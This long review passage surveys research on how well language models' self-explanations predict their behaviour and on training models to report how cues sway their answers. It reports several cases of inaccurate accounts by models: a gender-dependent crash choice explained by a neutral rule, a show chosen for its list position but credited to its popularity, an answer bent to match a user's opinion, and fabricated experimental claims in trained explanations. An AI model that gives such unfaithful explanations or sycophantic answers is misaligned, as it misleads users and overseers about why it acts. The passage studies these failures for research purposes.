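Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of their seven data sets are tables of people, such as patients, employees or bank customers, with 8 to 13 features each, which they turned into short descriptions. The seventh, Moral Machines, asks which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. For the six tables, they took the edited inputs from the same data instead of inventing them, so each describes a plausible person who differs from the original in one or two features. Five models served as observers, four of them also among the 18. These are some of the averages:

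| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models produced explanations that helped an observer predict their answers, and the best closed about a third of the gap to perfect prediction. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not clearly better.

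Even a perfect explanation can't let an observer predict every answer if the model's answers are partly random. Mayne and colleagues reran Qwen 3 32B many times and found that an observer who always knew its most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved nearly half of that gain.

This is good evidence that explanations contain something useful on average, but they can also mislead. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into a barrier, killing four men inside, instead of swerving into four women who were crossing on a red light. It explained that a car should generally stay on its course. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

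In the income data, changes to a person's education were more likely than other changes to reveal a misleading explanation, but changes to race, sex or age were not. These data therefore do not show that models mainly conceal social bias, which such cases might suggest.

Some of the gain comes from observers wrongly predicting a change less often. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they made this error 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. If two thirds of the answers stayed the same, that reduction would account for at least three quarters of the gain for every observer. An explanation could reduce these errors just by making the original answer sound well supported, and explanations that a different model wrote for the same answer also produced most of the gain.

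Better observers also gained less. Accuracy rose by about 5 points for the two strongest, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their normalized gain was also lower, at about 24% compared with 33% to 36%.

### What human readers gained

People, the intended readers of most explanations, seem to gain much less from them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a yes-or-no follow-up, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

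That combination is a concern for anyone who offers explanations to build trust. One participant switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but GPT-4 did not.

The study's main warning is that the result depends on which follow-up questions the researchers choose. Three language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and the others came from specific kinds of edit:

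| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Relevant facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All" changed to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |

With 100 predictions in each row, the differences in gain are too small to rank the edits. The differences in difficulty are much larger. On the easy follow-ups, many participants predicted that GPT-4 would answer the same way. Some of the hard ones changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed.

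Hong and Roth also used language models as observers, and explanations helped these models far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from the scoring. The observers could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker model scored 40.5% on one kind of yes-or-no question. This is below chance, which suggests that declining counted as an error and that explanations raised the score partly by prompting more guesses. The models' predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, so large gains for model observers are weak evidence that people would benefit.

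### Why open-ended behaviour gives a different result

Karvonen and colleagues measured simulatability on behaviour that nobody had planted. An investigator model read replies to prompts that were mostly real user requests, picked out surprising behaviour, and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its written reasoning it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. An observer who trusted the written reasoning would have predicted that moving the show would make no difference.

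In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B explained such behaviour before any special training. Five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change that behaviour. They predicted no better with the explanations than from the conversation alone.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ from the positive ones because the tasks differ. A model that classifies a patient has a short list of features to weigh, whereas an odd mistake in a long, messy conversation could come from almost anything in it. The choice of model probably isn't the reason, since both studies included Qwen3-8B, and its explanations had a normalized gain of 29.2% on the structured questions.

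Some of Mayne and colleagues' results support this suggestion. They also tested BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that were written by hand, not drawn from a table. The normalized gain there fell from 35.6% to 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and from 34.9% to 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. But Moral Machines builds its scenarios from templates, so it is as structured as the tables, and its average gain was only 6.0%. For Gemma 3 12B the gain was −30.4%, meaning that the explanations made predictions worse. Both sets concern ethics or social bias, so their subject matter could explain the low scores just as well as their format.

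*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) later tested reading comprehension, which involves neither tables nor ethics. Three small open models answered a question about a passage, and an observer predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised the observer's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points. Explanations can therefore help an observer predict a model's answers about ordinary text.

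However, the reasoning may have helped by revealing facts about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning also depends on the task. In an earlier study, Hong and Roth found almost no difference between the two kinds of explanation, and Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' ordinary explanations helped more than their reasoning, which was about five times as long.

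What the observers already knew may matter as much as the task. Mayne and colleagues' observers saw only the model's answer before they received the explanation, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' observers had the model's full written reply from the start. That reply may already contain much of what an explanation would add.

Capable observers can also do well by working out the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers on test cases, half of which the classifier had got wrong. An observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several data sets, observers scored over 70% given only a task description and the category names, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations changed few of their predictions, and helped most clearly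 when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

The choice of edits probably widens the difference further. Mayne and colleagues asked each model to list the most important factors, and the edits to the tables changed one or two of a dozen or so features, so an explanation had a good chance of mentioning the changed features. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the edits that had no effect were ones the investigator had thought promising enough to try. An observer can't tell those from the edits that worked by using an explanation that merely sounds plausible.

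So the task format is at best part of the reason. A cleaner test would keep Karvonen and colleagues' cases but show the observer only a short description of the behaviour at first, then the explanation, then the full reply. If the explanation helped only until the observer saw the reply, the two studies would largely agree. Chatbot users have normally read the whole reply before they ask for an explanation, so the finding of no gain is more relevant to them.

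## Training models to predict their own changes of answer

Developers don't normally train chatbots to predict their own changes of answer, which could explain the poor results described so far. Each removal test produces a self-query and its correct reply, so nobody has to write training examples by hand.

### Turning removal tests into training data

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Run the removal test on thousands of prompts that contain a cue.
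2. Turn each pair of answers into a self-query with a label, which is the reply that would have been correct.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples. This means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the labelled replies become more probable.
4. Ask the same kind of question about prompts that were not in the training data.

Li and colleagues trained models to predict their own changes of answer, using 12,642 MMLU questions, each followed by a hint that named a random option. The correct prediction was either that the answer would stay the same without the hint or what it would change to. Their strictest score, exact match, requires the model to predict correctly both whether its answer changes and what the answer is without the hint. Qwen3-8B scored 8.9% before training and 83.4% afterwards, though its prompt before training may not have mentioned removing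 the hint. Llama 3.1 8B went from 8.1% to 63.8%.

Qwen's score is the higher of the two, but Llama's is better evidence that a model can learn which hints will sway it.

A random letter out of four matches the answer Qwen would have given anyway about a quarter of the time, so following the hint can change the answer on at most about 75% of questions. By the paper's counts, Qwen's answer changed on 67%, so it followed the hint most of the time. A fixed rule that finds the unhinted answer and predicts a change whenever the hint names a different one would therefore be right about whether the answer changes roughly 92% of the time. The trained model named the correct unhinted answer 90.6% of the time. Combining that with the fixed rule would give an exact match of about 0.906 × 0.92, or 83%, almost exactly the trained model's score. Training may have taught Qwen to ignore the hint when asked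 and to predict that it usually follows hints, without teaching it to recognise the cases where it doesn't.

That explanation doesn't work for Llama. Its hint gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question", and only 37% of its answers changed. The same rule, or always predicting "no change", would be right in at most 63% of cases. The trained Llama named the correct unhinted answer 75.3% of the time, so a fixed rule would have given it an exact-match score of about 47%. Llama scored 63.8%, so it must have learned something about which questions the hint would affect.

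### When the labels go out of date

Li and colleagues scored the trained models on how well they predicted the original models' answers. They chose this measure because they consider it more useful to explain an existing model than to insist that the trained one describe itself. But someone who uses the trained model wants to know about that model's answers, and fine-tuning can change them because the same weights produce both the reports and the answers.

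In the metals example, the original model answers B with the professor's sentence and C without it, so the label is "would change to C". Suppose that after some training the model stops deferring to professors and answers C either way. The correct reply is now "would not change", but the label is still "would change to C", so further training on it teaches the model to describe how it used to behave.

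Guo and colleagues tried to limit this drift. They trained the model to minimise a penalty, or loss, with two parts:

loss = −log(probability of the labelled report) + λ × (distance between the original model's answers and the current ones)

The first part of the loss is small when the model gives the labelled report a high probability. The second part, the behavioural regulariser, uses the KL divergence to compare the probabilities that the original and current models give to possible answers. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. λ sets the weight of the second part. With λ at 0, the answers can drift from the original model's, and the main experiments set it to 1.

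The regulariser reduced the drift but didn't stop it. On hinted MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's about 86% of the time during training with the regulariser, and about 54% of the time without it. Guo and colleagues could then check whether the reports described the original model or the trained one when the two behaved differently.

The reports described the trained model better than the original model, even though every training label came from the original. On hinted MMLU questions, the reports matched the trained model's behaviour 88% of the time and the original's 78.5% of the time. Where the two models behaved differently, the reports matched the trained model in 79% of cases. The figure was 82% for verdicts on Reddit disputes, where the removable text was an instruction to judge the person in the post. It was 63% for refusals,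 where the removable text described the user's role, such as a teacher preparing health materials. Refusals were the hardest of the three because another model had to judge whether each free-form reply was a refusal.

Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They also found it in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen models with 4 and 32 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b. Without the regulariser, Qwen3-8B's reports instead described the original model better than the trained one.

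A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B that learned from the trained model's behaviour predicted it correctly only 78.5% of the time, which suggests that training didn't just make the behaviour simpler and easier to describe. The trained model also correctly reported both changes and non-changes, so it wasn't always giving the same reply.

A more interesting explanation is that the model can learn the reports most easily by reusing whatever already produces its answers. The reports then change with the answers when the answers change slightly, but if the answers change a lot, the labels no longer match the model's behaviour and it has to learn the reports separately.

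### How wrong the labels can be

Guo and colleagues tested this idea by relabelling the training questions at every step. They made a chosen share of the labels match the model's current behaviour and replaced the rest with wrong ones. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or below, the reports became poor descriptions of both the current model and the original. The model's answers stayed about equally far from the original's throughout, so coupling depended on how well the labels fitted the current model.

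At 60% agreement, the correct label is still the most probable one for any question, so a perfect learner could work out what to say. The collapse must therefore come from how this model learns under these settings, not from missing information. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was five times as high as in the main experiments. At the usual rate, wrong labels did so little damage that the researchers couldn't see a threshold.

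Results from training on another model's labels are hard to reconcile with a general 70% rule. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B's labels with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, still using the regulariser to keep its answers close to the original Qwen's. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of questions. Even when every label came from Llama, the trained Qwen described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's or the original Qwen's, although the match with its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. The lower learning rate may explain why its descriptions still matched its own behaviour best, or Llama's labels may do less harm than random errors because the two models often make errors on the same questions.

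Other results also count against agreement as the full explanation. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from its labels, yet widened the gap in favour of its current behaviour. The researchers also used LoRA, a common way to save computing power by training a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Coupling appeared only if the add-on was large enough. With small add-ons, the model's answers still drifted, but its reports didn't change to match. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a complete account of when coupling occurs.

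### Looking for a shared mechanism

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes many numbers, called activations, for each piece of text at each layer. In activation patching, researchers copy some activations from one run into another and see how the output changes.

Guo and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same hint, chosen so that removing the hint changed the model's answer to only one prompt in each pair. They copied activations between the two prompts, one layer and one position at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and its report. If answers and reports use the same internal computation, the copies that change one should also change the other.

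The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the regularised model, 0.53 in the model trained without the regulariser, and 0.20 in the untrained model. This is good evidence that regularised training ties the reports more closely to the process that produces the answers.

However, these figures concern the answer the model gives with the hint, while a self-query is mostly about the answer it would give without the hint. When the researchers repeated the test with the unhinted answer, the correlation appeared only when they copied activations in one direction, and the largest effects were about half the size. The two prompts shared less text in that version, which made the measurement noisier. The patching results are therefore stronger evidence of the model's access to its current answer than of its ability to work out a different one.

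Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of activation patching. The task was to predict whether changing particular activations would change the model's output, and to what. Training raised Qwen3-8B's exact-match score from 5% to 64%. Qwen3-8B was trained separately for this task, so the result doesn't show whether training on one kind of self-prediction helps with another.

### Reports about newly learned behaviour

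Developers usually train a model in several rounds, so it would help if its reports stayed accurate as the model changed, without new labels. Guo and colleagues tested this with questions about an invented science, such as which label a fictional catalogue gives to a "sorvian crystal". They trained Qwen3-8B to answer these questions and, at the same time, to report on hinted MMLU questions, but included no self-reports about the invented science in its training.

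The model still reported correctly on 90.5% of the invented questions it had learned to answer. It scored 79.8% on new invented questions, although its training included no answers or reports for them. It always followed the hint on these, so the difficulty was in naming the more or less arbitrary letter it would have picked without the hint. A model trained only on the MMLU reports predicted its answers no better than chance.

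The reports also tracked changes in behaviour caused by less artificial training. In one experiment, the extra training used warm, empathetic replies, which are known to make models more sycophantic. The model's reports about hints matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. They also matched the new behaviour better than reports from a model without the extra training did. Developers might therefore be able to use such reports to notice when training has made a model more easily swayed.

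After training on refusal reports and general web text, a model scored about 5 points lower on grade-school maths and nearly 7 lower on a test of truthfulness, though a model trained on hints and ordinary conversations lost at most about 2 points on any test. The method also requires the model's behaviour to vary. Models refuse most harmful requests whatever role the user claims, so nearly every label is "would not change", and a model can learn to predict that every time.

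### Finding causes that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, the model learned to report on one kind of cue and then answered questions about the same kind. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a much wider range of causes, and built the CHIVE pipeline to find them:

1. **Sample:** run the model many times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real user requests from a collection called WildChat.
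2. **Screen:** have an investigator model read the replies and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. **Investigate:** have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, rerun the model on each version, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. **Verify:** have a judge model check whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

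In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies.

The investigator renamed the two parameters to a and b, and the error fell to 1 reply in 30. Showing the function without the rest of the script made little difference, and adding a comment to explain what max and min did still left the error rate at 73%. Naming the parameters "upper" and "lower" gave an error rate of 57%. Gemma had apparently treated the names as the limits of the range, although it worked through the arithmetic correctly before stating the wrong result.

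Each experiment becomes a yes-or-no question about whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The format and the 50-point and 15-point thresholds are the same as in the self-queries about planted cues.

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 36,824 such questions and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 40,368, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers in each set. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 28,330 investigations of the smaller model, which cost about $26,000. The larger model investigated itself, so its improvement can't come from a stronger model's choice of experiments.

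### Transfer to planted cues

The researchers then gave both models the self-queries about users' opinions and MMLU cues that the untrained models had failed. None of the training had targeted these tests. The table shows each rate before and after training:

| Model | Questions | False positive rate | True positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Moral disputes | 1.00 → 0.09 | 1.00 → 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.87 |
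| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.99 → 0.53 | 0.99 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Moral disputes | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | MMLU | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.19 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.72 |

In the first row, a model that had said "yes" to everything learned to distinguish most of the real effects from the others, even though its training contained no such test.

The other rows are less impressive. On MMLU, the smaller model still wrongly predicted a change in about half of the cases where the cue had no effect. The larger model answered "yes" more often and was still very reliable when it did, but it missed 89% of the real effects on moral disputes. Removing the cue had an effect in half of the cases in each test, so the report-behaviour gap can be calculated from the table. The smaller model's gap fell from 50 points to about 5 on moral disputes and from 49 to 18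 on MMLU. The larger model's gap fell less, from 50 to about 45 on moral disputes and from 40 to 27 on MMLU.

The larger model ranks the cases better than its replies suggest, so using a few measured cases to set a lower threshold for "yes" might recover a good part of the missing "yes" replies without more training.

Both models also improved substantially on new CHIVE investigations. Some of these came from WildChat, like the training data, and others came from PETRI, which the training hadn't covered. PETRI is a tool that puts models through simulated scenarios to look for bad behaviour. On every set, the trained models' AUROC was within 0.03 of what Claude Opus 4.8 got from reading the same conversation.

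The main results leave out behaviour with a vague or unstable cause, such as a story whose hero gets a different name after almost any edit. The trained models also did well on claims with vague causes, where training might be expected to help least. Qwen3-8B and the larger model both had an AUROC of 0.85 on these claims, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for Opus.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a regulariser like the one in the introspective coupling experiments. It kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve the model's predictions, so stale labels were probably not what limited the model. The regulariser could still be useful because a developer could add this training at the end without altering how the finished model behaves. It also preserved the model's ability to reason at length, which training without the regulariser damaged.

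### Training models to explain themselves freely

A yes-or-no question covers only the cause it names, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to answer "why" questions. They used 21,780 explanations for the smaller model and 33,922 for the larger one. Each was a first-person report that listed the causes of a behaviour, the experiments that supported them and the alternative explanations that the experiments had ruled out.

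Karvonen and colleagues call the results weaker and mixed. On the cue tests, the larger model's accuracy at crediting the cue only when it had an effect rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The smaller model didn't improve. Before training, it almost never named the user's opinion as a cause of its moral verdicts. After training, it did so in most cases, whether the opinion had an effect (84%) or not (82%).

The results on new investigations were worse. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest of the five observer models but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations were confident and specific, often describing what would happen after a particular edit, but they were often wrong. These errors do more harm to strong observers, which can already predict fairly well from the conversation and may abandon a correct prediction because of a false claim about an experiment.

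The training material may have encouraged this. In the randomNum example, the model would learn to report that it gets the range right about 97% of the time when the parameters are called a and b. The investigator had measured that figure, but the model had only the original conversation, so it was learning to state experimental results it had never seen. Shorter explanations alone don't seem to fix this, though, because training on a single paragraph about the cause worked about equally well.

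A more encouraging result came from behaviours with a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase. The trained models named the trigger more often than the untrained ones did. Karvonen and colleagues treat this as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training explanations and the answers used for scoring.

### Training the reasoning that comes before the answer

Hase and Potts leave out the self-query and train the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Their method rewards reasoning that lets another model, the simulator, predict what the answer would be without the cue:

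1. Run the model on a question with a cue and without it.
2. Show the simulator the cued question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and have it predict the answer to the question without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state plainly how the cue affected the answer. Try up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely, then repeat.

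In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion in its reasoning but argued that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still answered no, but readers could now see that it did so to match the user's opinion.

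On MMLU questions with cues, training raised the G-mean by 35 points. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator went from detecting 12% of the cases in which the cue changed the answer to detecting 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms after training. Telling Qwen3-235B in the prompt exactly how the researchers would test its reasoning raised its G-mean by only 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

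The improvement also carried over to new material. A smaller gpt-oss model trained only on MMLU improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions. On six kinds of cue absent from training, the G-mean rose from 35% to 61% for the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and from 35% to 70% for the one with 235 billion, but this largest model did not clearly beat the one with 30 billion.

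Training helped much less with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking an option as incorrect. Even when Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on such cues, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The model learned the training examples perfectly but couldn't apply what it had learned to new questions. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

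### From cues to ordinary questions

Hase and Potts ran a second version of the training without cues. A language model wrote related questions instead, for example by swapping "most" for "least" or asking about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy on these questions rose by only about 2 points.

The contrast between 35 and 2 is real, but the numbers are on different scales. The 35 is a G-mean, which rises steeply when a model starts to mention cues it had almost never mentioned before. The 2 is accuracy on questions the researchers selected because the simulator and the model would answer them differently.

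Even the 2-point improvement somewhat overstates the reasoning's contribution. Measured against predictions made without the reasoning, that contribution grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on questions about justice. On the other two sets, everyday ethics and law, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict with or without the reasoning. There was no improvement on MMLU.

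Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why ordinary questions are so much harder. They reversed the usual order by leaving the cue out of the original question and adding it to the altered one. The model then had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue that wasn't in the question. It guessed which cue to discuss, and when the altered question contained a different one, the explanation was useless to the simulator. When the original question contains a planted cue, the model has something specific to explain. Almost anything could change in an ordinary question, so no explanation of reasonable length can cover every possibility.

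A self-query avoids this difficulty by naming the edit. This is probably part of why the CHIVE models did well on new behaviour when they answered yes-or-no questions but not when they wrote explanations. So far, training has made models much better at judging a suggested cause than at finding the cause themselves.

It is less clear how much variety the training data needs. Hase and Potts trained separate models on cues and on ordinary questions, and saw no transfer between the two. Karvonen and colleagues trained on varied behaviour in real conversations and did see transfer to planted cues. Their data was more diverse, but they also used about three times as many examples as Li and colleagues, and their models answered a direct question instead of volunteering the cause. A fair test would train one model on planted cues and another on the same number of varied edits, then ask both the same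 yes-or-no questions about behaviour from real conversations.

All the models trained in these studies have open weights and between 4 and 397 billion parameters. The largest improved the least on moral disputes, so the strongest commercial models may not learn to report their own changes of answer more easily than Qwen3-8B did.

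## Self-knowledge or a good guess

When a trained model correctly reports that a professor's opinion changed its answer, it may be using information about its own workings, or it may be guessing from the prompt, as any outsider could. In the 1970s, psychologists argued over the same question about people.

### What people say influenced them

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this account, people usually explain their own judgements by picking a plausible cause, using the same common sense they would use to explain someone else's.

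In one of the experiments, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked students to read the file of a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The students rated her on qualities such as intelligence and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how each detail would affect a reader.

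This is a removal test on groups. Some students never read about the coffee, so the difference between the groups shows its average effect. The students' reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses. Except for judgments of intelligence, the reports had little relation to the real effects.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that agreement between participants and observers can't show that the participants lack access. If people generally know how a spilled coffee affects them, observers will guess correctly, and a participant with perfect self-knowledge will agree with them. Agreement counts against self-knowledge only when both groups are wrong, as they mostly were here. The paper also argues that the data could reflect demand characteristics (hints about what the researcher expects). The experiment compared averages, so it couldn't show whether the students who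 reported the most influence were the ones most influenced. A later reanalysis found clear evidence that the students had some access.

With a language model, an experimenter can run the test on a single case and give an outsider as much evidence about the model as the model gets about itself.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

The simplest outside comparison is a transcript-only reader, a second model that sees the same text and predicts how an edit would change the first model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the reader in their tests with planted cues. After training, Qwen3-8B had a higher balanced accuracy than Opus on moral disputes (0.87 against 0.78) and a lower one on MMLU (0.65 against 0.83). We can't conclude much about self-knowledge from either result, because training had given Qwen evidence about its own habits that Opus never saw, and Opus is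 a far more capable model.

*Looking Inward* introduced a stricter test, which trains the outsider too:

1. Choose two models of similar ability that behave differently.
2. Record how one of them, the target, behaves on thousands of prompts.
3. Train both models on the same examples to predict that behaviour.
4. Compare their predictions about the target on new prompts.
5. Swap the roles and repeat.

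Both models now have the same evidence about the target. If the target still predicts its own behaviour better, it may be using information that the other model can't get. Researchers call this privileged access.

The swap is needed because one of the models may simply be better at predicting. Suppose models A and B get these scores:

| | A predicts A | B predicts A | B predicts B | A predicts B | Average self-advantage |
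|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model predicts itself better | 80% | 65% | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| A predicts both models better | 80% | 65% | 60% | 75% | 0 points |
| The models tie | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The average self-advantage is

½ × [(A predicts A − B predicts A) + (B predicts B − A predicts B)]

In the second row, A beats B by 15 points whether the target is A or B. The two differences cancel out, so A's lead when it is the target isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

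A tie is harder to interpret. The target may have no privileged access, it may have access but too little training to use it, or the text may already reveal everything that access would add. If the outsider wins, it may be more capable, or the target's labels may have gone out of date during training. *Looking Inward* guards against out-of-date labels by training the outsider on how the target behaves after its own training, which if anything favours the outsider.

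Even if each of two models predicts its own answers better than the other model does, that doesn't prove that either looks inward. As *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out, the advantage could come from differences in what the two models learned or how they learn. Suppose model A wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When asked what it would answer, A says "Sydney" because of that belief, without consulting anything about itself. Model B has to learn about A's mistake from examples. A third model with the same false belief would also predict A's answer correctly.

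Li and colleagues have evidence that a model's close relatives share its advantage in describing its own features. They trained several models to describe which kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B, and another model graded the descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features. Its close relative Llama 3 8B did about as well, scoring 77.0, while the less similar Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

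### Conflicting results

*Looking Inward* asked models for properties of short answers, such as the second letter of the next animal in a list or whether the next number would be even. It didn't ask for the answers themselves because a model can repeat its usual answer just by ignoring the rest of the prompt. The models were trained on six data sets and tested on six others.

After training, each of three models predicted itself clearly better than the outsiders did, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. More training examples didn't help the outsider catch up, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama 70B stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

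The advantage disappeared when the question was whether a user's opinion, or the follow-up question "Are you sure?", would sway the model. Both models learned to predict this better than chance, but the target did no better than the outsider. Li and colleagues then found a large advantage for questions about hints, and Karvonen and colleagues found none for the more varied behaviour in their CHIVE investigations, although they used the same two models:

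| Study | Prediction | Target | Target's accuracy | Outsider's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking Inward* | Property of a short answer | Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| *Looking Inward* | Property of a short answer | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| *Looking Inward* | Effect of "Are you sure?" | Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Answer without the hint, and whether it changes | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
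| Li and colleagues | Answer without the hint, and whether it changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of an edit on varied behaviour | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | No advantage | Matches the target |

The self-advantage averages about 15 points in the first two rows and 16 points in the study by Li and colleagues, so a difference in general skill can't explain either result.

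Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model has an advantage in explaining its own answers in free text. They replaced the model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, and measured how well observers could then predict the first model's answers to related questions. Using the model's own explanation instead raised the normalized gain by 1.7 to 4.3 points, with the smallest increase for the Gemma 3 family and the largest for GPT-5.

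Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that part of this advantage may come from models having access to their own written reasoning, which observers don't see. Gemma 3, the only family without such reasoning, had the smallest advantage. Observers had roughly 29 points of accuracy left to gain, and 1.7% of that is about half a point, or one more correct prediction in 200.

This comparison also doesn't give the models the same evidence. The outside models had no training on the first model's behaviour, and each explained its own answer instead of the first model's. If a model believes that new employees are likely to quit, it will tend to say so in its explanations and predict accordingly. Its explanation would then fit its later answers better than another model's explanation would, even if it never inspected how it reached those answers.

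### Why the results might differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, but this mostly just describes the conflict. They also suggest that this access may take longer to appear when the behaviour is more varied, because both models must first learn how the target generally behaves. They trained each model on 23,944 examples.

The little evidence available is against this explanation. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe Llama's features, Llama's own advantage was largest when training data was scarce. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. Describing features is very different from predicting the effect of an edit, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues could test it by training both models on increasing amounts of data and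 checking whether the target begins to outperform the other model.

A better explanation for the result with hints may be that Li and colleagues require the model to name the answer it would give without the hint. The model can do this by ignoring the hint and answering the multiple-choice question as usual, which is close to the kind of question *Looking Inward* deliberately avoids. The outsider, however, has to learn which letter another model would pick, including when that model is wrong.

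The scores for Llama 3.1 8B support this. Llama beat Qwen by 7.5 points (75.3% against 67.8%) at naming the answer Llama would give without the hint, but by only 2.9 points on a separate score for predicting whether the answer would change.

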